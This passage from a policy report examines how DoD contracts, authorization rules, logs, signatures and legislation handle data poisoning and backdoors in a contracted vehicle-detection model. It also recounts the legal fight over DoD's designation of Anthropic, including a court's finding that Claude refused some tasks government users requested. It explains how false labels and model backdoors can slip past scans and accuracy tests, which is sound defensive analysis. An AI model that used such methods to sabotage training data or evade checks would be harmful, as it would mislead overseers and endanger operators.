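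Subcontractors have trouble getting answers from the government too. At a November 2026 House hearing, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a small manufacturer in Georgia, asked for a way for subcontractors to send questions about protected information directly to the government and get answers by a set deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Similarly, a labeler's question about whether a canvas-roofed truck counts as a bus goes up through a supervisor and the prime contractor, and many labelers will guess instead of asking.

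The supplier of the pretrained model keeps its history secret for commercial reasons. It has spent money on the training data and doesn't want competitors to copy it, and a full list of images might also invite claims from their owners. Under DoD guidance from October 2026, officials who buy language models may ask suppliers for information about training and evaluation, depending on the system's use and risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is meant to check that the models are accurate and politically neutral, and it doesn't cover a vehicle detector.

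The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has gone further with a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026, though it also covers only language models. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a contractor may have to meet the requirements even if another company controls the model. The contractor must then report changes and security incidents that it can learn about only from that company. In the running example, a clause like this would make the prime contractor responsible for the supplier's conduct without letting it see any more of the supplier's work.

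Classification limits what the parties can tell each other. The program office may know where an image was taken, while the engineer who trains the detector is not cleared to know. The model supplier's staff may have no clearances. If the detector fails on a classified image, the office can't send that image to the supplier, but it can sometimes find an unclassified image that produces the same failure.

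Markings on unclassified information can have a similar effect. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that inconsistent markings lead companies to lock down whole data packages when only a small part needs protection. Giddens added that engineering drawings can't be neatly separated into sensitive and harmless parts. A labeling guide would be hard to separate for the same reason, because the class definitions that a second firm needs for an independent check are also the sensitive part.

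Some gaps in what each party can see are useful. The program office hides its test images from the prime contractor on purpose, and giving the supplier the labeling guide would only add people who could leak it.

### How DoD authorizes a model

Before a system runs, an authorizing official has to accept its cybersecurity risk, a decision called the authorization to operate. Under DoD's July 2025 guide, an AI system's infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, storage, networks and security software that host the model, needs this authorization. The model instead goes through Assess Only, in which a cybersecurity team assesses a component and adds the results to the file of the system that will host it.

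In the running example, the prime contractor's engineers would scan the detector and its software, fix what they find and retest the detector to check that the fixes did no harm. They would then assemble a body of evidence. DoD wants it to include the model's origin and training background, the scan and test results, a record of changes and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components. An assessor reviews this evidence along with the infrastructure evidence and sends the package to the authorizing official, who can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. If a serious weakness remains, the official has to refuse or justify the approval in the tracked list of open weaknesses.

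DoD acknowledges that no single standard defines how much evidence is enough. It also states that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. A poisoned label can go undetected under this division of labor because the cybersecurity team looks for software weaknesses and finds none, while the testers look at accuracy and find it normal. In the running example, the package might contain clean scans, a complete list of software libraries, the name of the model supplier and a test report of 95%. Every item would be accurate, but the detector would still report one type of truck as a bus.

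The entry on training background is the best place to catch this. DoD does not specify what the entry must contain, so a program office could ask for the name of the labeling firm, the version of the labeling instructions and the results of an independent audit. A data card, which the guide's glossary describes as a document on how an organization collected, processed, used and secured a dataset, would also suit this purpose.

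Weak evidence can spread to other programs. DoD encourages offices to reuse one another's authorization packages to avoid repeating tests, as long as they review the evidence against the new use. An office that adopted the vehicle detector this way would inherit any gaps in the first package. Time pressure may make the review harder. Congress has told DoD to set mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

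### Where labelers fit in the guide

Appendix B of the DoD guide matches threats to security controls from a standard government catalog. No row names labelers or labeling firms. Labels come up in one threat, model poisoning, in which an attacker gets into the training environment and adds data, changes labels or alters the learning process. DoD notes that poisoned data can also arrive through the supply chain. It advises programs to secure the training environment, use due diligence when buying datasets and monitor training to make sure the model learns from the correct data. A dishonest labeler at a subcontractor can supply false labels without entering that environment, and those labels are part of the data the program meant to use.

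Several controls in the appendix could still apply to labeling if a program office chose to read them that way:

- personnel screening (PS-3), for checking labelers before they get access
- provenance (SR-4), for recording who made and changed each label
- supplier assessments and reviews (SR-6), for inspecting the labeling firm
- notification agreements (SR-8), for requiring the firm to report a break-in
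- external system services (SA-9), for holding a rented labeling platform to the program's security rules
- cross-organizational audit logging (AU-16), for matching the subcontractor's records with the prime contractor's

DoD recommends cross-organizational logging for the infrastructure layer but not for models, although tracing a false label from the detector back to a labeler depends on that kind of record. DoD also lets each program choose its controls, so an office that applied none of the six to its labeling firm could still claim to have followed the guide.

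DoD's authorization policy covers systems used to develop AI models for the department, and a program office could read it more strictly and argue that a labeling platform is one of them. The platform would then need its own authorization, which would show that it has proper passwords, logs and software updates, but not that the labels made on it are correct.

The official receives two kinds of evidence about work done outside the authorized system. The program office can reproduce some of it, for example by recomputing a file's fingerprint, rerunning a test or relabeling a sample of objects. The rest consists of statements, such as the subcontractor's assurance that it screened its staff or the supplier's assurance that it cleaned its data. The official can confirm who made such a statement and when, but not whether it is true. Most evidence about labeling and pretraining consists of these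 statements unless the program pays someone to check.

### Fingerprints and signatures

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is commonly 256 bits long. Changing one label among 1,000,000 produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same one. If the prime contractor computes the fingerprint of a delivery and it matches the subcontractor's, the two companies have the same file. The subcontractor has to send its fingerprint by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace the file could also replace a fingerprint stored beside it.

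A digital signature solves that problem. The sender signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone who held the secret key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the file was sound when it was signed, or that the signer had looked at it.

The timing of the signature therefore matters. If the subcontractor signs only the finished delivery, an intruder can alter the database at any time during the months of labeling. If the platform signs each label as the labeler saves it, a label edited later will no longer match its signature. The labeler's own false entries still pass, but they are tied to one account. This protection fails if someone steals the signing key, so the platform should keep it where neither labelers nor ordinary administrators can copy it.

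### Bills of materials and logs

For the running example, an AI bill of materials would list the imagery, the labels, the labeling guide, the pretrained model and the training software, with a version and a fingerprint for each. The list is its author's own declaration. The program office can check some entries against its own copies of the imagery, but it can't check that the list is complete. A supplier might also describe its training data as "proprietary images", which would be accurate but too vague to be useful.

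A detailed bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. If researchers announce that a popular university model contains a backdoor, an office with this list can find out in minutes whether its detector is derived from that model. Without it, the office has to ask the prime contractor, which has to ask the supplier, which may not know.

DoD's requirements for such lists mostly concern software. A software bill of materials for the detector would name its libraries but omit the 1,000,000 labels. A newer DoD instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and "significant datasets" involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record goes into the evidence package alongside the software list. The rule covers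 AI as a programming tool, so it doesn't clearly extend to the data that trained a detector, but DoD could include that data with a small change of wording.

A provenance log records each action in more detail, including who drew a box, who changed it and when. An auditor who finds one false label can use the log to find every other label from the same account. The log can't show that the account's owner was at the keyboard or was being honest. It is also of little use if the firm deletes it when the contract ends, since a false label may not be discovered until the detector has been in use for years.

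A labeling firm that is reluctant to hand over a log containing its employees' names can instead send the program office a fingerprint of the log every evening. The fingerprint doesn't disclose the names, but if the office later obtains the log for an investigation, it can recompute the fingerprint and learn whether anyone has changed the entries since that evening. A refinement called a hash tree combines the fingerprints of individual entries in pairs until only one remains. The firm can then prove that one entry out of 1,000,000 belongs to the log by disclosing it with about 20 other fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than 1,000,000.

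The model supplier could similarly deposit fingerprints of its training images with a third party and keep the images themselves secret. If investigators later identified a set of poisoned images, they could check for matching fingerprints. Only exact copies would match, so they would miss an image that the supplier had resized. Nobody could judge the quality of the data from the fingerprints. But the deposit would commit the supplier to one account of what it used, making it harder to change that account after an accident.

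### Audit rights and incident notices

An audit right is a contract term that lets a customer inspect a company's records, premises or staff. It may deter some misconduct, but it produces evidence only when someone uses it. An inspection covers only what the inspector examines that day, and a firm given two weeks' notice can fix or hide problems beforehand. At the labeling subcontractor, an inspector could compare logins with work schedules, watch adjudicators settle disputed cases and select 100 bus labels for relabeling. If only the prime contractor has the right to inspect, the program office will see only the prime contractor's summary, and the prime contractor may not want to report that it chose a bad subcontractor.

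Written statements have some value because lying in them is risky. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data as a common risk under the False Claims Act, a federal law against false claims for government money. A company that certifies its data therefore has a reason to check it first. But the law targets parties that knew, or recklessly ignored, that a claim was false, so a prime contractor that repeated a labeling firm's lie in good faith would probably not be liable.

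An incident notice tells the program office that a company has discovered a problem and reported it. Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an intruder getting into the subcontractor's platform during the contract is 5%. The firm would notice half of such intrusions and report four out of five of those it noticed. A firm with an intruder would then stay silent 60% of the time. If the contract ends without a notice, the chance that there was an intruder is

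(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3%

The program office has learned something, but much less than it might assume. Better detection at the subcontractor would make the silence more informative.

Notices also take time to pass through several companies. If each has 72 hours to tell the next, news of a break-in at the subcontractor could take six days to reach the program office, and news of one at the company that rents out the labeling platform could take nine. Meanwhile, the prime contractor might train on the affected labels.

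The table compares the forms of evidence by whether they would reveal four attacks on the running example.

| Evidence | Labeler enters false labels | Intruder edits labels before the subcontractor signs the delivery | Intruder edits labels after signing | Supplier's model contains a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the delivery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bill of materials | No | No | Yes, if it includes fingerprints | Only after someone reports a listed source |
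| Append-only log of labeling | No, but it identifies the account | Yes, if someone compares it with the labels | Yes, if someone compares it with the labels | No |
| Audit of the subcontractor | If the auditor samples the right labels | If the auditor compares labels with the log | No, the subcontractor's copy is intact | No |
| Incident notice | If the firm catches the labeler | If the firm detects the intruder | If the company that was broken into detects it | If the supplier discovers it |

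The last column is nearly empty because a program cannot get the supplier's own records. The program has to rely mainly on scanning the pretrained model and testing its behavior.

### Certification of contractors

DoD's cybersecurity rules for contractors also apply to subcontractors that handle certain government information. DoD checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers sensitive unclassified information, mainly controlled unclassified information. Congress launched the effort in the fiscal year 2020 defense authorization act, and DoD completed the rules in autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

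In Phase 1 of CMMC, companies assess themselves. Phase 2 would have added outside assessors from November 10, 2026, but DoD suspended it in July because of concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). On September 3, DoD told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments. The self-assessments and security obligations remain.

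In the running example, the labeling subcontractor would still have to protect controlled imagery, but the program office would have only the firm's word that it did. An outside assessment would be better evidence, but it would reveal little about the labels because the scheme is designed to protect government information. A firm can guard its imagery perfectly and still employ someone who sabotages the labels.

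A prime contractor may demand outside certification even though DoD no longer does. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey of defense contractors by Redspin, a company that employs CMMC assessors. Among prime contractors, 23.3% said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. Among subcontractors, 76.6% had heard nothing from their prime contractor about the pause. Redspin has a commercial interest in certification, so its respondents may be more committed to it than most. Even so, two programs with similar data might now receive quite different evidence about their labeling firms, depending on what each prime contractor demands.

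### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress addressed AI security more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, Section 1512 requires a DoD-wide AI cybersecurity policy that addresses model tampering, supply chain attacks, malware in model files, and standards for testing and auditing (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). DoD must also review its current practices and report the gaps to the armed services committees.

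Section 1513 is more important for labels. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it requires a security framework that covers data poisoning in the supply chain and tampering by adversaries. DoD must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The Congressional Research Service places data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute names it in section 1513. This matters because Congress set a date for the section 1512 policy but none for the framework.

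| Requirement | Section | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 | June 16, 2026 |
| Report to the armed services committees on current practices and gaps | 1512 | August 31, 2026 |
| Security framework, including data poisoning | 1513 | No date |
| Change to procurement rules | 1513 | No date |
| Update to Congress on progress | 1513 | June 16, 2026 |

It is unclear whether DoD has met these deadlines. The act requires it to send the report and the update to congressional committees but not to publish them, so the lack of a public document would not prove that DoD missed a deadline. The framework could take years. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC was slow to take effect and that many contractors were unprepared when it did. Congress also told DoD to build the framework as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible, and CMMC's outside assessments are now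 on hold.

Even a finished framework might not apply to the labelers. Section 1513 covers the data used to develop an AI system, which would include the 1,000,000 labels. But its security requirements apply to a "covered entity", one that itself has a contract or other agreement with DoD to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. In the running example, only the prime contractor meets that definition. The labeling subcontractor and the model supplier deal with the prime contractor, so DoD would have to add a flow-down clause to bind them. A labeling firm that the government hires directly, as NGA did for Sequoia, might be covered if labeling counts as development.

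Under the section, the requirements must also be narrowly tailored, and the framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems that may interest attackers most. A small vehicle detector might not get high priority, even if its mistakes could be deadly. The passage on insider threats refers to DoD's own workforce, so it probably does not apply to a contractor's labelers.

Another provision, Section 1533, may eventually fill part of the gap. It calls for a team to be formed by June 2026 and to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements. If the team also defined what records of a model's training background must contain, every program office could ask for the same labeling records instead of writing its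 own list.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Such a clause would be demanding for a supplier that hosts the model, since it can normally modify the model at any time. A prime contractor that holds the model files could comply far more easily.

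### The bill for fiscal year 2027

The House passed its version of the next defense authorization act by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). An earlier draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, included a DoD program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. With a shared reporting program, if a labeling firm worked for five programs and reported a break-in to only one, the other four might learn of it from DoD.

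Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, S. 5601, on September 29. It would require large AI contractors to tell DoD within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to report on their personnel vetting and supply chain security, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The bill covers only companies that have or seek at least $100 million in DoD contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The prime contractor in the running example would probably fall below the threshold, and its labeling subcontractor almost certainly would.

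Neither proposal had become law by late November 2026. Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

### Binding rules, cost and small suppliers

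The best argument for binding rules is that a single program office has little bargaining power. A commercial model supplier may lose nothing by refusing one small customer's request for training records, but it would be more reluctant to refuse if every DoD contract required them. Rules also protect honest subcontractors. A labeling firm that pays for secure logs and independent checks has higher costs than one that doesn't, and may lose the contract if the prime contractor compares only price and reported accuracy.

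In Redspin's survey, 78.2% of respondents were continuing toward certification or already had it despite the pause. This is weak evidence of what companies would do if DoD had never planned to require certification, so it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary. Many of those firms had presumably started because they expected certification to become mandatory, and their customers may still insist on it.

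Cost is a serious objection. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, testified at the November hearing that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an outside CMMC assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass. That is almost $40,000 per employee. If the labeling subcontractor in the running example charged $1 for each of the 1,000,000 objects, the same bill would take about a fifth of its revenue from the contract. A firm with 100 labelers would probably face a larger bill but could spread it over other customers.

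Expensive rules can also weaken security. If only a few labeling firms can afford to comply, more programs will depend on the same firms and share the risk of a break-in, as under Sequoia. Some commercial model suppliers may decide that DoD's business is not worth the disclosure. Congress evidently shares part of this concern, since section 1513 requires DoD to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development.

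The most important evidence about labels costs much less than certifying a company's entire network. If a labeling log used 1,000 bytes for each of the 1,000,000 objects, it would take up about a gigabyte. Fingerprints and signatures cost almost nothing once the software is in place. Incident notices are cheap to send, although detecting incidents is not. DoD could therefore reasonably require these items from every company that touches training data, however small, and reserve outside assessments for firms that hold sensitive imagery on their own systems. Lattie made a similar argument about CMMC when he urged DoD to focus on the information that matters instead of lowering its standards. Independent relabeling costs more, and the program office should pay for it because the office gains the most from an honest result.

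Small firms may not need to hold the imagery. Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of a technology reseller, proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building systems to store it. The idea suits labeling better than manufacturing, where Giddens said workers would still need printed drawings on the shop floor. If the program office or prime contractor ran the environment, labelers would log in to it, and the customer would hold the records of their logins and edits from the start. That would close the widest gap between the labeling firm and its customers. But the environment would be an attractive target, especially if many programs shared it, and its administrator could alter the labels and logs together unless someone else held the daily fingerprints.

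## How trust is assigned to each stage

Contracts, logs and signatures give the program office evidence, but it still has to decide how far to rely on each company's work. In supplier vetting, the office considers who owns the company, where it operates, its staff's nationalities and security clearances, and whether it has misled customers before. Artifact verification instead checks what the company delivered, using relabeled samples, scans, tests and records such as bills of materials.

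With assumed compromise, the office supposes that an adversary already controls a stage and asks what would limit the damage, instead of trying to find out whether the stage is sound. The answer depends on the rest of the system, such as whether a second detector would catch the first one's mistakes or whether a person checks each detection before anyone acts on it.

Vetting happens mostly before the contract and covers everything the firm later delivers, but it goes out of date when the firm changes owners or doubles its staff. Verification costs money with every delivery. Assuming compromise requires design work and computing, and it slows operators down if they have to confirm results.

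### The labeler and the model supplier

Suppose the labeling subcontractor in the running example is American-owned and all 100 labelers hold clearances. The supplier of the pretrained model is also American, but its engineers have no clearances, and it built the model on a public one from a foreign university.

| Method | Labeling subcontractor | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | High trust, because the owner is known and the staff hold clearances | Moderate trust, because the owner is known but the people behind the earlier model are not |
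| Verification | High trust if a second firm relabels samples from every class, otherwise unknown | Low to moderate trust, because scans and tests can miss a backdoor |
| Assumed compromise | The detector misreads one type of truck, and an independent test set would expose it | The detector fails when a trigger appears, and a second detector built on another model would limit the damage |

Vetting and verification both support trusting the labeler here, but they can give different results. If anonymous crowd workers had drawn the boxes, the labels would fail vetting but could still pass verification, because an analyst can see that a truck is mislabeled "bus" no matter who labeled it. Crowd labels that an independent team has checked are arguably safer than unchecked labels from a cleared firm, although a program with classified imagery can't use crowd workers.

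Nobody can tell that a weight is wrong by looking at it, so the program relies much more on the supplier's reputation when deciding whether to trust the model. If the supplier were Chinese instead of American, the vetting result would change completely, but a scan of the same weights would give the same result. Neither check would establish whether the model contained a backdoor.

If either contractor is assumed to be compromised, the labeling firm could do more precise harm to this program than the model supplier, even though it is the more trusted of the two. An adversary at the labeling firm has the labeling guide and knows which truck matters. Someone at the model supplier has to guess what customers will use the model for, and the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning. The supplier could, however, harm many programs at once.

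### DoD's procedure for critical components

DoD sets out its own procedure for the most important parts of a system in Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*. The program first does a criticality analysis to identify the functions that the mission depends on and the components that perform them. It then seeks threat information about the suppliers of those components and chooses countermeasures, such as using a different supplier, testing more, or concealing that the buyer is the military. The 2012 version described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

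Criticality analysis suits the vehicle detector fairly well. If the mission depends on recognizing one type of military truck, the analysis identifies the 500 examples of that truck, the labeling guide's rule for separating trucks from buses, and the adjudicators who settle close calls. It also has to include the classes in which an adversary could hide the trucks. The 5,000 objects labeled "bus" make up only 0.5% of the dataset, so the program could check them all thoroughly.

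The request for threat information suits datasets less well than processors. A processor has a part number and a maker that an analyst can look up. It often has a lot number too, so if one lot turns out to be bad, the program can find the other processors from it. A dataset has no part number, and two deliveries with the same file name may differ in thousands of labels. A single delivery may also combine the subcontractor's work, bounding boxes from an earlier contractor and suggestions from a pre-labeling model, so a request about "the supplier" would produce a report on only one of these sources.

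The program office can create its own part number from the dataset's version and fingerprint, then list every organization that contributed to that version. Some of those organizations will be small firms that intelligence agencies know nothing about, so an empty report on one of them would not mean that it was safe.

Countermeasures also work differently for labels. The program can replace a suspect chip with another maker's, but a second firm has to redo suspect labels, so the program would probably replace only those for the critical classes. Hiding the buyer is also harder. Maven's early crowd workers did not know whom they were working for, but labelers who spend months drawing boxes around military trucks in overhead imagery can guess who the buyer is.

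### Seven kinds of data

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, starts from data instead of components. It divides the data in the supply chain into seven parts, which would appear in the running example as follows.

| Part | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Training data | The imagery and 1,000,000 labeled objects, plus the supplier's own images |
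| Testing data | The program office's reserved test images |
| Models | The pretrained model and the finished detector |
| Model architectures | The layout of the network's layers and connections |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced |
| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | The connection to a hosted model, if the supplier delivers no files |
| Software development kits (SDKs) | The supplier's tools for building on its model |

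Sherman's list can help a program identify parts it might otherwise forget. A program office that thinks of the model as one file might not ask who designed the architecture, which Sherman warns attackers can manipulate to create a backdoor. But the list has no separate part for labels. They presumably belong to the training and testing data, which puts the labeling firm, the imagery's owner and the supplier's web scrapes in one category, although the program would trust them to very different degrees. The list also doesn't rank its parts, whereas DoD's procedure starts with a ranking. A program could use the list to check for missing parts, then apply criticality analysis to what it found.

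Sherman then compares the seven parts with established security practice. Access controls, monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks. He identifies at least two that those controls do not address, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. He recommends filtering data for the first and testing a network's behavior and architecture for the second. Both methods are forms of verification and have the weaknesses that the label and scanning experiments revealed.

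For everything else a program gets from outside, Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, modeled on the checks that banks and exporters make on their customers. In his example, someone using test datasets from a university website should ask whether the university made the data or only hosts it, and whether outsiders can upload anything. These questions are more useful than asking for the university's nationality, because the answers show who could have changed the data. At the labeling subcontractor, the equivalent would be a list of everyone who can edit a saved label, including staff at the company that rents out the platform.

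He also criticizes Washington for focusing on one kind of data at a time, first the quantity of training data and more recently model weights. The two most prominent uses of supplier trust in 2026 continue that pattern, since both concern model makers rather than labeling firms.

### The ban on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops language models, and High Flyer is the Chinese investment firm behind it. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits DoD from using or acquiring their AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defense secretary can waive it case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from the systems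 of the intelligence agencies.

This rule vets by nationality, and a contracting officer can apply it without technical skill. It does not require evidence of a backdoor, which would be hard to find. The rule is a reasonable precaution because a government that can pressure a company could make it plant a backdoor. The research waiver also makes sense, because people who build scanners need to study the models they are worried about.

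Like any supplier ban, this one is hard to apply when a permitted company has built on a banned model. The Congressional Research Service's summary doesn't specify how much additional training would turn a banned model into a permitted one. It describes a ban on AI systems and doesn't mention labels, so a program could exclude every Chinese model and still use labels from a platform it had never vetted.

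### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic is an American company that DoD had already vetted. Defense and intelligence agencies have used its language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the California court's order, DoD granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, DoD asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that DoD would otherwise either designate the company a supply chain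 risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. DoD's chief information officer then ordered its products removed from DoD systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in DoD work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

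DoD gave its grounds in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that DoD would be running a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk grew during the talks as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, notes that media reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

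Anthropic replied that it could not do what DoD feared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated several of its points as undisputed. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what DoD types into it. A new version must completely replace the old one, after DoD and cloud providers test it without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic also told DoD before the designation that it did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and it had repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another vendor.

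DoD then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

The two courts that heard the case applied different laws and reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
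|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Broadest conduct covered | Subverting a system | Manipulating a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, federal district court in California | September 25, 2026, federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down | The judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

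Lin ruled that the first law is aimed at covert acts, which don't include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that DoD had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it due process and skipped required steps. One of those steps was a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael instead. In any vetting scheme, a dispute over contract terms can easily become a security finding if the official negotiating with a supplier also assesses its loyalty.

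The D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState reports, but the motive was irrelevant under the second law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority found that the restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. It also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

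Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes this reasoning. It notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the court considered it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory push updates. Lin's order describes one episode of refusals in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She found that the usage limits on DoD's version were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas thought it could enforce them through training. Both could be right, since a company that cannot change a deployed model still decides how it trains the next one.

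In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read together with the hostile acts listed beside it. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing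 is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November, and the designation under the second law remains in force.

### Tampering and dependence

The designation is poor evidence of tampering. Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the D.C. Circuit's majority didn't rely on such a suspicion, because it counted the company's publicly announced restrictions as a risk. A program office that sees "supply chain risk" beside a supplier's name should therefore find out whether the label refers to possible tampering or to the supplier's restrictions. A scan might detect a hidden change to a model, but it won't help if the supplier refuses to license the next version.

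The case is much better evidence about dependence. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that DoD needed Claude, and the removal order gave offices that had built on it 180 days to replace it. Suppose the government designated the model supplier in the running example. If the prime contractor needed 60 days to license a replacement, 30 to fine-tune and shrink it, 45 for the acceptance test and 60 for the security assessment, the process would take 195 days and miss the 180-day deadline. A second model that had already passed the test would solve this problem and help expose a backdoor in the first.

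The prime contractor would also have to find out where the product was used. The labeling subcontractor might have used Claude to draft its labeling guide, or rented a platform that runs on it. An AI bill of materials would help identify the detector's own components but might not list a tool used to write the labeling guide. National Law Review reports that contractors are already receiving requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and that some may remove them entirely because the limits of the ban are unclear.

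A vetting result can also become outdated within weeks, for reasons that a contractor who chose the supplier a year earlier could not have discovered. DoD had not identified any supply chain risk at Anthropic before March 2, the day before the formal designation. The company's owners, nationality and clearance were the same as in 2025, and DoD had not found a fault in the model, but the company's relationship with DoD had changed.

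### Insiders, hidden backdoors and priorities

Vetted organizations can still have dishonest insiders. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Vetting also doesn't stop someone from stealing an honest labeler's password. These risks are smaller when other safeguards limit what one person can do, as random task assignment and relabeling by a second firm do for the labels. At the model supplier, an engineer who can edit the training script might plant a backdoor alone, and no customer would see the script. Insiders are therefore a bigger problem for the model, where the program depends most on vetting.

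One objection to verification is that a backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests, as experiments by Gu and colleagues showed. In the Anthropic case, Lin criticized DoD for not explaining why its tests of each new Claude model would fail to reveal hidden biases. DoD could have cited research like this, but the argument applies to every supplier of a large model, so it would not have justified excluding only Anthropic.

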